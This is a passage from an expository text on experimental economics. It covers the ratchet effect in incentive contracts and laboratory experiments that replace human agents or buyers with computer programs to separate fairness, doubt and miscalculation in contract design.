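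The contrast was sharper among participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Their target was 400 clicks. Under the complicated contract, someone who clicked 500 times in each round earned about $1.08. Doing nothing in the first round halved the second-round target, so someone who then clicked 500 times earned $1.20. The best choice in the first round was therefore not to click at all, but participants averaged 425 clicks.

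### What made the ratchet hard to see

Abeler and colleagues suspected three features of the complicated contract and added them to the simple contract step by step in further experiments on the same website.

| Contract | Best number of clicks when holding back pays | Average clicks | Participants who mentioned a reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple: first-round earnings subtracted | 204 | 211 | 80% |
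| also a small random change in the target | 204 | 247 | 71% |
| also a target that rises with first-round clicks, instead of the subtraction | 0 | 362 | 58% |
| also pay described in "standard minutes" instead of money | 0 | 425 | 40% |

Each step moved people further from the best choice. The largest change came when the ratchet changed the target, and so the pay for each later click. That should have cut first-round effort from 204 clicks to none, but effort rose by 115 clicks. A worker facing a subtraction can choose the best speed for each round separately, but with a moving target, the best speed in one round depends on the speed in the other. Someone choosing among ten speeds then has 100 combinations to compare instead of 20.

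The wording of the instructions does not seem to have been the problem, since those for the simple contract were slightly longer than those for the complicated one and scored as harder to read.

Under the complicated contract, agents made errors besides failing to notice the ratchet. They averaged 425 clicks, but the average would have been about 295 if the 40% who mentioned a reason to hold back had stopped clicking and everyone else had ignored the ratchet. Many of those who saw the ratchet must have underestimated how much it mattered, although some may have noticed it only when the researchers asked at the end.

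People who overlook a small part of the ratchet can work almost as hard as those who miss it altogether. According to the published appendix, a participant with the simple contract would click 491 times if they ignored the future loss, about 450 times if they took three-quarters of it into account, and 204 times if they saw all of it. This is because even small rewards keep people working hard. Cutting the piece rate from 50 cents to 1 cent per standard minute lowered clicks only from 491 to 388, so people who think they will keep even a small part of their pay go on clicking hard. They therefore have to understand the ratchet almost completely before their behaviour changes much, which may be why ten months in the warehouse made so little difference.

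### Who noticed

The researchers also gave the warehouse workers the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Under the complicated contract, workers who got zero or one right showed essentially no response to the ratchet, while those who got two or three right held back. Under the simple contract, even the low scorers responded, though less than the high scorers. About 64% of people in representative samples score zero or one.

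A test of backwards induction, the reasoning that the standard prediction depends on, did not reliably predict who held back, and neither did a test of whether people consider several decisions together. The link with one measure could be luck, since several were tested, but it appeared again among the participants on Mechanical Turk.

Among 154 workers who had taken part in the ten-month warehouse trial, those who showed more signs of noticing the ratchet online had also slowed down more in the warehouse when their speed set the targets. A one-standard-deviation increase in these signs was associated with a slowdown of roughly 6.5%. The trial came first, so these workers may have learned about the ratchet there, but most of their colleagues had the same opportunity and did not learn about it.

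The experiments do not show why some people missed the incentive. Some may never have thought about the next round, and others may have decided that working out the incentive was not worth the effort.

### Earlier tests of the ratchet

Earlier laboratory experiments disagreed about whether the ratchet effect exists, possibly because their contracts took different forms. Ananish Chaudhuri (1998) ran a principal-agent game in which the principal did not know the agent's costs but could learn about them from the agent's choices, and he found little sign that agents held back effort. Abeler and colleagues point out that current effort in his game changed the reward for each unit of later effort, as it did in their complicated contract.

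Cooper and colleagues (1999), who studied Chinese students and managers, and Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) did find a ratchet effect. In both experiments, a principal who learned that an agent was productive took money off the agent's later earnings without changing the reward for extra effort, much as in the simple contract. In the 1999 study, managers held back less than students, and Cooper and colleagues suggested that the managers' lower education might explain this.

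Eric Cardella and Briggs Depew (2018) also found a ratchet effect, in an experiment first circulated as the IZA paper *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*. Their participants did a real task instead of choosing an effort number, and their piece rate fell if output passed a threshold. A threshold may be easier to notice than a target that moves with every unit of work. But these experiments differed in many other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Abeler and colleagues provide the controlled comparison, because they changed one feature at a time.

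Some workers outside the laboratory understand the ratchet well. In 1952 the sociologist Donald Roy described machine-shop operators who held back to protect their future pay, and a later study found that 27 tree planters slowed down when fast work could lower their piece rate. Factory owners of the early twentieth century often cut piece rates without warning and never raised them. Workers who felt cheated may have had more reason to teach one another to work slowly than warehouse staff whose targets could rise or fall.

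### Who gains when workers miss it

A worker who overlooks the ratchet does work that is worth more to the firm than the pay that would compensate the worker for the effort, so the mistake raises total surplus, as in the parcel example. According to the 2023 version, the warehouse firm would have had to raise bonuses by at least 30% to get the same effort from workers who noticed the ratchet.

This comparison holds the contract fixed, but a firm whose workers understood the ratchet might offer different terms. Abeler and colleagues also calculated total surplus and profit for a firm that set the most profitable targets for such workers. Both were higher with workers who overlooked the ratchet, under every set of preferences they considered.

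Whether workers gained or lost depended on those preferences. At values matching the more plausible estimates of labour supply, overlooking the ratchet raised the firm's profit by less than 2% and the total surplus by little more than 1%, but it cut what workers gained from the bonus scheme by over 40%. Workers gained from overlooking it only if they responded to pay much more strongly than those estimates suggest, because the firm would then have set targets 10% to 15% higher for workers who saw the ratchet, leaving them with less. So within the model, the gain in efficiency is fairly secure, but workers may not share in it.

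### What a principal should do about each mistake

Agents' mistakes can lead principals to offer more or less pay. A principal who expects agents to misread or miscalculate their incentives has reason to pay more than the equilibrium contract specifies, or at least to make the reward clearer. But if agents are expected to ignore the future, the principal can pay less for the same effort.

The principal rarely benefits when an agent misreads the contract in a hidden-action game. An agent who mistakes (0, 25), which pays 0 or 25 depending on the outcome, for a flat 25 signs and chooses low effort, and one who notices only the possible zero may refuse. The remedy is a contract whose consequences are easy to see, and the clicking experiments suggest that plain wording does not guarantee this.

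When agents miscalculate their payoffs, the principal needs to offer a larger reward for the better result, as with the noisy agents in the logit model. Helping agents with the arithmetic costs less, but it can backfire if the principal depends on their goodwill, as the payoff table in the gift-exchange game suggests.

Stronger rewards can also backfire when the agent has several tasks and pay depends on an imperfect measure of them. A warehouse that pays workers per scan may get more scans but also more broken goods. Nuño-Ledesma (2025), in *Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts*, tested this by having participants act as agents under contracts that either followed the theory or departed from it. When the measure was a poor match for the principal's goals, strong incentives could raise effort but reduce the principal's profit. When it was a good match, incentives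 weaker than the theory recommends did less harm than expected.

This result makes weak incentives in laboratory contracts look less foolish. One possible reason is that some effort does not depend on pay, as with the warehouse workers who clicked 347 times for nothing. But the result is about agents with several tasks, and it does not carry over directly to Keser and Willinger's game, where a small cut in the gap between the two payments can switch a selfish agent from high to low effort.

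Ignoring future consequences is the mistake a principal can profit from, by using a contract complicated enough to hide the agent's reason to slow down. The contract must still make the reward for working harder clear, or the principal loses the effort that the bonus was meant to buy. The advantage also depends on who the agents are. The Mechanical Turk participants, who scored higher on the reflection test, responded to the ratchet more strongly than the warehouse workers, and a group that talks about its pay may learn faster than its members would alone.

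A contract can be deliberately unclear without relying on the agent to make a mistake. In the theoretical paper *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) consider an agent with two tasks who knows which one is easier and would put most of their effort into it. If the principal does not reveal which task will earn more, the agent has a reason to work on both. This exposes the agent to more risk, and a cautious agent will want compensation for it. The warehouse contract does not require such compensation, because workers who do not notice the ratchet do not ask for any.

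Principals can overlook the ratchet effect too. In early discussions, some of the warehouse firm's managers did not seem to have considered that updating the targets would give their workers a reason to slow down.

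## What changes when the other player is a computer?

A principal may overpay because they overlooked something, as the warehouse managers did, because they want to be kind, or because they expect a person to refuse a harsh offer. Experimenters can separate these explanations by replacing the agent with a computer program and telling the principal. A program has no feelings to hurt, nobody collects its earnings, and the experimenter can announce the rule it follows. If principals still overpay, fairness is unlikely to be the reason.

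When the agent is a computer, the principal has nobody to be kind to. Whether the principal is still unsure how the agent will respond depends on the program's rule. Some programs choose whatever earns them the most on average, like the selfish agent in the theory, so a principal who knows the rule has no reason to doubt the response. Others accept each offer as often as human agents did in earlier sessions, so the principal still has to worry about refusals.

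| The principal faces | Could overpay out of kindness | Could overpay out of doubt about the response | Could overpay by miscalculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person | yes | yes | yes |
| a computer that copies people | no | yes | yes |
| a computer that maximises its profit | no | no | yes |

Researchers can also reverse the roles and let a computer make offers to human agents. An agent who refuses a profitable offer from a computer punishes nobody, so the agent is probably making a mistake or avoiding risk.

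### Wages for agents with hidden costs

In *Contracting under Incomplete Information and Social Preferences*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2013) used computers in both roles in a hidden-information experiment with 720 students in Cologne. The principal offered the agent a wage between 0 and 100 points for a job worth 100 points to the principal. In one version, the job cost the agent either 20 or 80 points, with equal chances, and only the agent knew which. In another, it cost 40 or 60.

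When the agent's cost is 20 or 80, a wage of 20 attracts only low-cost agents and earns the principal 80 points half the time, or 40 on average. A wage of 80 attracts everyone but earns only 20, so theory predicts a wage of 20. When the cost is 40 or 60, a wage of 60 attracts everyone and earns 40, while a wage of 40 earns 30 on average, so theory predicts a wage of 60.

Principals played 15 rounds with changing partners, and the averages below come from the last ten. In separate sessions, 48 students per version made offers to a computer that copied the human agents. The last column shows the most profitable wage for the principal if agents behaved as Hoppe and Schmitz estimated.

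| Agent's cost | Predicted wage | Average wage offered to people | Average wage offered to the computer | Most profitable wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 80 | 20 | 45.4 | 46.8 | about 35 |
| 40 or 60 | 60 | 68.1 | 67.0 | about 69 |

Principals offered the computer almost exactly what they offered people, so their own kindness explains little of the extra pay. The principals who faced people formed only six independent groups, so the test could have missed a small difference.

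When the cost was 40 or 60, principals paid roughly what a selfish principal should have paid these agents. The predicted wage of 60 would have earned the principal about 21 points on average, compared with 28 for a wage of 69. When the cost was 20 or 80, principals paid about ten points too much. About a third of this excess came from a few wages above 80, which could attract high-cost agents. The rest looks like caution or miscalculation, since principals paid the computer just as much.

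### Refusing a person and refusing a computer

Hoppe and Schmitz also ran versions in which agents did not know their cost at first but could pay 6 points to learn it before deciding whether to accept. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 20 or 80 and the wage is 40. Accepting without finding out loses 10 points on average, and refusing earns nothing. An agent who pays to find out can accept only when the cost is 20. This gains 20 points half the time, or 4 on average after the fee, so a selfish agent should pay.

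An inequity-averse agent may refuse instead. With an α of 0.15, the average Hoppe and Schmitz estimated for this version, the agent's dislike of earning less than the principal almost exactly cancels the 4 points.

Hoppe and Schmitz gave another 48 agents the same wages as before, but told them that a computer was making the offers. Selfish agents should pay to find out their cost at wages from 32 to 67. At roughly these wages, 74% of agents did so when the offer came from a person and 90% when it came from the computer. Among agents who decided without knowing their cost, the share who refused the offer fell from 28% with a person to 4% with the computer.

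The arithmetic was the same whether the other player was a person or a computer, so miscalculation cannot explain the difference. Most of the outright refusals must have been a response to the person making the offer or to that person's profit. Hoppe and Schmitz also gave participants in the computer sessions a standard set of lottery choices, and those who chose more cautiously did not behave significantly differently from the rest.

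### Fairness and mistakes in one model

The quantal response model can allow for both mistakes and social preferences. Hoppe and Schmitz first assumed that participants were as averse to inequity as Fehr and Schmidt inferred from ultimatum experiments, with an average α of 0.85. In three of the four main versions of the game, this fitted the data worse than assuming that everyone was selfish.

They then estimated a single α for each version from the agents' choices, which improved the fit in all four. The last two columns below show each model's improvement in fit over random choice, as a share of the largest improvement possible.

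| Agent's cost | When the agent learns it | Estimated α | Fit with selfish agents | Fit with inequity-averse agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 80 | before deciding | 0.07 | 97% | 98% |
| 40 or 60 | before deciding | 0.20 | 89% | 98% |
| 20 or 80 | only after paying 6 points | 0.15 | 83% | 89% |
| 40 or 60 | only after paying 6 points | 0.25 | 77% | 88% |

These agents were much less averse to inequity than responders in ultimatum games, for whom the same method gives an α of 0.61. One reason may be that people judge a wage for a job differently from a share of a sum of money. Another may be that refusing an offer is a weaker punishment when costs are hidden, because the principal may assume that the agent's cost was high. When principals could see the agent's cost, the estimated α rose from 0.07 to 0.28 in the 20-or-80 version but hardly changed in the 40-or-60 version.

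Principals seem to have expected some agents to be more sensitive to unfairness than others. They offered an average of 73.8 when they knew an agent's cost was 60, but 68.1 when it could be 40 or 60. A very generous wage persuades even the high-cost agents most sensitive to unfairness to accept, but it overpays low-cost agents who would have accepted less.

Erlei and Schenk-Mathes, by contrast, found that social preferences did not improve the fit of the logit model in their hidden-action experiment. The two results may differ because mistakes and inequity aversion can explain the same refusals. In the first row of the table, adding inequity aversion raises the fit by less than two percentage points, so a similar experiment could easily find no improvement.

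The agent's task also differs between games. An agent who knows the cost and only has to accept or refuse a wage makes few mistakes, so refusals driven by unfairness are easy to identify. In a hidden-action game the agent also chooses effort, often with very little at stake, and errors in that choice can hide the effect of resentment. The estimates also depend on the form and strength of the social preferences that researchers assume, as the failure of the ultimatum-game values shows. Refusals fell when a computer made the offers, which is stronger evidence for social preferences than any of these estimates because it does not depend on a model.

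### Sellers who charged a computer more

*Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2013; journal version 2015) reports an experiment with 954 students that used a computer player programmed to maximise its profit. A seller could sell a buyer either a good product or a basic one. In the main version, half the buyers valued the good product at 100 and the basic one at 40, while the other half valued them at 40 and 30. The seller did not know which kind of buyer they faced.

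In theory, the seller should offer the good product at 90 and the basic one at 30. A high-value buyer gains 10 points from either and is assumed to take the good one, while a low-value buyer takes the basic one. The seller earns 60 points on average, compared with 50 from selling only the good product at 100, or 40 from selling it to everyone at 40.

About 71% of sellers offered both products, and nearly all of those menus gave each kind of buyer a reason to choose the intended product. But the average prices in these menus were 58 and 23. If every buyer had chosen selfishly, those prices would have earned the seller about 41 points instead of 60.

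When a profit-maximising computer played the buyer, about as many sellers offered both products as with human buyers, but they charged much more, which brought their prices much closer to the theory's. Sellers therefore knew how to design the menu and had discounted it because the buyers were people. The computer removed both kindness towards the buyer and doubt about how the buyer would respond, so this result alone cannot show which of them led to the discount. Doubt is the more likely reason, because principals in the wage experiment paid no less when kindness was ruled out but doubt remained. Sellers had good reason for doubt, since 28% of low-value buyers who received a menu bought nothing.

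Principals can still be kind in other situations. In the Munich experiment, most principals paid voluntary bonuses after the agent had worked hard for them, but a principal making a first offer has no earlier effort to reward.

### Paying most for a middling result

In the sellers' game, most participants found the right kind of contract. Flannery and Roberts tested principals on a hidden-action contract with a much less familiar shape. Each agent started a round with 20 points and could spend 12 of them on high effort. The principal's return could be low, medium or high.

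| | Return of 12 | Return of 36 | Return of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| High effort | 0% | 75% | 25% |

The highest return is equally likely whatever the agent does, so paying for it does not motivate effort. The medium return proves that the agent worked hard. Hard work costs the agent 12 points and produces the medium return with probability 0.75. To motivate it, the principal has to pay at least 16 points more for the medium return than for the lowest (16 × 0.75 = 12). The best contract is (0, 16, 0), which pays only for the medium return and leaves the principal 27 points on average. A principal who pays nothing gets low effort and earns 21.

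This contract is non-monotonic, and Flannery and Roberts chose the numbers so that caution and fairness would still lead to a non-monotonic contract. The contract (0, 16, 12) ensures that a hard-working agent never ends up with less than the original 20 points, and (0, 16, 14) gives both players 23.5 points on average. Both contracts pay most for the medium return. Only a player who wants equal payoffs after every result, rather than on average, has a fairness reason to prefer a contract that rises with the return.

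Twenty-five principals played with human agents and forty with a computer that chose the effort with the higher average payoff. The principals knew this rule. They played three practice rounds and then five for money.

| In the paid rounds | Human agents | Computer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that paid most for the medium return | 15% | 33% |
| Contracts that gave a selfish agent a reason to work hard | 14% | 39% |
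| Agents who worked hard | 40% | 39% |
| Principal's average total profit | 86.6 | 81.7 |

Replacing the human agent with a computer doubled the share of non-monotonic contracts, but two-thirds of the contracts offered to the computer still lacked the predicted shape. Principals whose contracts motivated high effort also overpaid the computer by almost 7 points on average, compared with 11 points for human agents.

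Principals earned slightly more with human agents than with the computer, though the difference could be chance. They did so because people often chose high effort when low effort would have earned them more. If the principal offers (0, 14, 20), for example, high effort costs the agent 12 points but raises their average payment by only 10.5, so the computer chooses low effort and the principal earns 16. An agent who chooses high effort anyway raises the principal's profit to 23.5. Human agents chose the effort that was less profitable for them in 43 decisions, and 38 of those benefited the principal. If every human agent had maximised their own profit, principals facing people would have earned over 10 points less than those facing the computer.

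Despite agents' goodwill, these contracts were not a good choice. A principal who offers (0, 14, 20) does better than one who offers nothing only if at least two-thirds of agents work hard. By the reported percentages, about 14 of the 24 contracts that Flannery and Roberts classed as fair but too weak to motivate a selfish agent got high effort. With selfish agents, a principal could have expected 105 points from paying nothing in all five rounds, or 135 from always offering (0, 16, 0). Both groups averaged well below 105 points.

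### What more rounds teach

More practice does not always lead to better choices. Principals in Brosig, Lukas and Riechmann (2010) had more rounds to learn than those in Lukas (2007), yet they chose the better, non-monotonic contract less often.

One explanation Flannery and Roberts mention is that agents in the 2007 experiment saw only the contract they received. Principals who did not have to justify passing over the alternative may have been more willing to choose an odd-looking contract. Both experiments also used two-period games with probabilities such as 43%, which makes it hard to learn from a few results. A principal may abandon a good contract after a bad draw or keep a bad one after a lucky draw.

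In Flannery and Roberts's simpler game, principals learned from the computer but not from people. When the agent was a computer, the share of contracts that would earn more than paying nothing was 22.5% over all five paid rounds and 27.5% over the last three, while with human agents it was 4% over both periods. The computer never worked hard under a contract that fell slightly short of making hard work worthwhile, so the principal could see that the contract had failed. Human agents often worked hard anyway, which gave principals less reason to improve such contracts.

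### Forty rounds with a computer buyer

A longer experiment gave principals more practice but a harder contract to design. In *Contract Complexity and Performance Under Asymmetric Demand Information* (Kalkanci, Chen and Erhun, 2011), 57 Stanford students acted as suppliers, each selling to a computer that maximised its expected profit. The computer knew whether average demand from its customers was 50, 90 or 130 units, but the supplier did not. Each unit cost the supplier 40 to make, and the computer resold it for 200.

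A third of the suppliers set one price. Another third set two prices and the order size at which the lower one applied. The others set three prices and two order sizes. Extra prices should help the supplier because they encourage buyers with high demand to order more.

| Contract | Decisions to make | Supplier's best possible profit | Supplier's actual profit | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
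| one price | 1 | 7,200 | 6,722 | 93% |
| two prices | 3 | 8,640 | 7,065 | 82% |
| three prices | 5 | 9,576 | 6,840 | 71% |

Adding a second price raised profits by much less than theory predicts, and adding a third did not raise them further. Suppliers with one or two prices improved over the 40 rounds, but those with three did not. They had particular trouble setting the order sizes. Correcting just one order size could raise expected profit by as much as 68%.

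The computer buyer earned more than theory predicts under every contract, so the outcomes looked fairer even though suppliers had no reason to be fair to it. With a single price, the supplier's best choice is 160, but suppliers charged 142 on average. At 142, the supplier's expected profit is only about 2% lower than at 160 (7,038 instead of 7,200), while the buyer's is 58% higher (3,161 instead of 2,000). A mistake that barely reduces the principal's profit can therefore look like generosity, and if the buyers had been people, an observer might easily have concluded that the suppliers cared about them.

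Kalkanci and colleagues also rule out loss aversion, because suppliers could not lose money. They rule out the usual form of risk aversion because it would have pushed the first price up instead of down in contracts with two or three prices. They explain the results with a learning model in which people give more weight to recent rounds and to options they have already tried. According to their estimates, suppliers stuck more to what they had done before as contracts became more complicated, discounting the profit they could have made from untried options by 55% with one price, 79% with two and 83% with three.

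### Ranking five contracts

Designing a contract and predicting how an agent will respond to it are separate difficulties. In *The Effect of Contract Structure and Intentions on Agent Effort*, Flannery and Roberts (2019) gave principals five ready-made contracts to rank, so principals did not have to design their own. The game was otherwise the same as before, and all 138 participants played with other people. A contract's rank set its chance of taking effect, from 40% for the top choice to zero for the last. Agents chose an effort level for each contract that could take effect.

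The table shows the sessions in which agents could not see the rankings. The profit column combines the payments with how often agents worked hard.

| Payment after a return of 12 / 36 / 48 | Agents who worked hard | Principal's expected profit | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 0 | 10% | 22.8 | 3.2 |
| 0 / 16 / 20 | 77% | 20.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 / 18 / 14 | 63% | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 / 14 / 22 | 35% | 15.2 | 2.8 |
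| 12 / 12 / 12 | 11% | 11.0 | 3.5 |

Agents mostly followed their incentives. The flat payment of 12 covered the cost of effort but produced hardly more effort than paying nothing. Agents also worked hard more often under (0, 16, 20) than under (2, 18, 14), although both contracts reward effort equally and pay the same on average. This suggests that some people dislike contracts that pay less for the best result, which gives principals some reason to avoid such contracts with human agents. The dislike only lowered the principal's profit by less than a point.

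Principals predicted these responses badly. On average, they ranked the most profitable contract fourth, and they ranked the generous contract (6, 14, 22) slightly ahead of (0, 16, 20), which earned them over 5 points more. Fairness does not easily explain the low rank of the contract that pays nothing, because that contract gives a selfish agent 20 points and the principal 21.

When agents could see the rankings, principals on average moved (6, 14, 22) to the top and moved the contract that paid nothing to the bottom. They apparently expected agents to reward kind intentions, but agents' choices hardly changed, and the principals earned less. Over the rounds, principals learned to rank the two most expensive contracts lower.

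These principals had already played the agent's part in two practice rounds. In the sessions with hidden rankings, 81% of them had worked hard under (0, 16, 20) and only 40% under (6, 14, 22), much as the real agents later did. They could have used their own choices to predict the agents' fairly well, but did not.

### What a computer opponent cannot show

A profit-maximising computer has no feelings and is perfectly consistent, and principals know this. In Flannery and Roberts's first experiment, about 57% of principals said they would have offered a different contract if the agent had been a computer instead of a person, or the reverse. Several worried that people would miscalculate, a few mentioned fairness, and none seemed concerned about attitudes to risk. One who had played with people called them "the morons playing today". Principals therefore treat a computer differently from a selfish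 person, whom they would still expect to make mistakes. The difference between offers to people and offers to a maximising computer partly reflects doubt about people's competence, so it overstates the effect of fairness.

The instructions may also help principals design better contracts. Flannery and Roberts told principals that the program would choose the action that made it the most money on average. Principals need to compare those averages when designing a contract, so the instructions may have led some of them to the right calculation. An experimenter could test this by giving the same hint to principals who face people.

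A computer that imitates people avoids both problems, but the principal still has to guess how people behave. Hoppe and Schmitz's principals knew that the program imitated earlier participants, but not how often those participants had accepted each wage. The ten extra points in the 20-or-80 version could therefore mean that principals guessed the acceptance rates poorly, or that they guessed well but chose the wrong wage. Showing principals the acceptance rates would distinguish between these explanations.

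When a computer makes the offers, nobody receives the principal's profit. Agents may accept more readily because no person meant to treat them badly, or because no person ends up richer than they are. An experimenter could separate these motives by letting a computer choose the wage and paying the principal's profit to a real participant.

None of these experiments used a computer in Keser and Willinger's game, where the unexplained result is that principals pay agents after the low gain. If the agent were a profit-maximising program, certain to sign and work hard under (0, 25), any average pay above that contract's would be wasted. If principals still offered the program something like (24, 45), neither sympathy nor fear of a refusal could explain it. If they stopped paying after the low gain, experimenters could test a program that copies people to see whether doubt about the agent's response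 was enough to bring the payment back.
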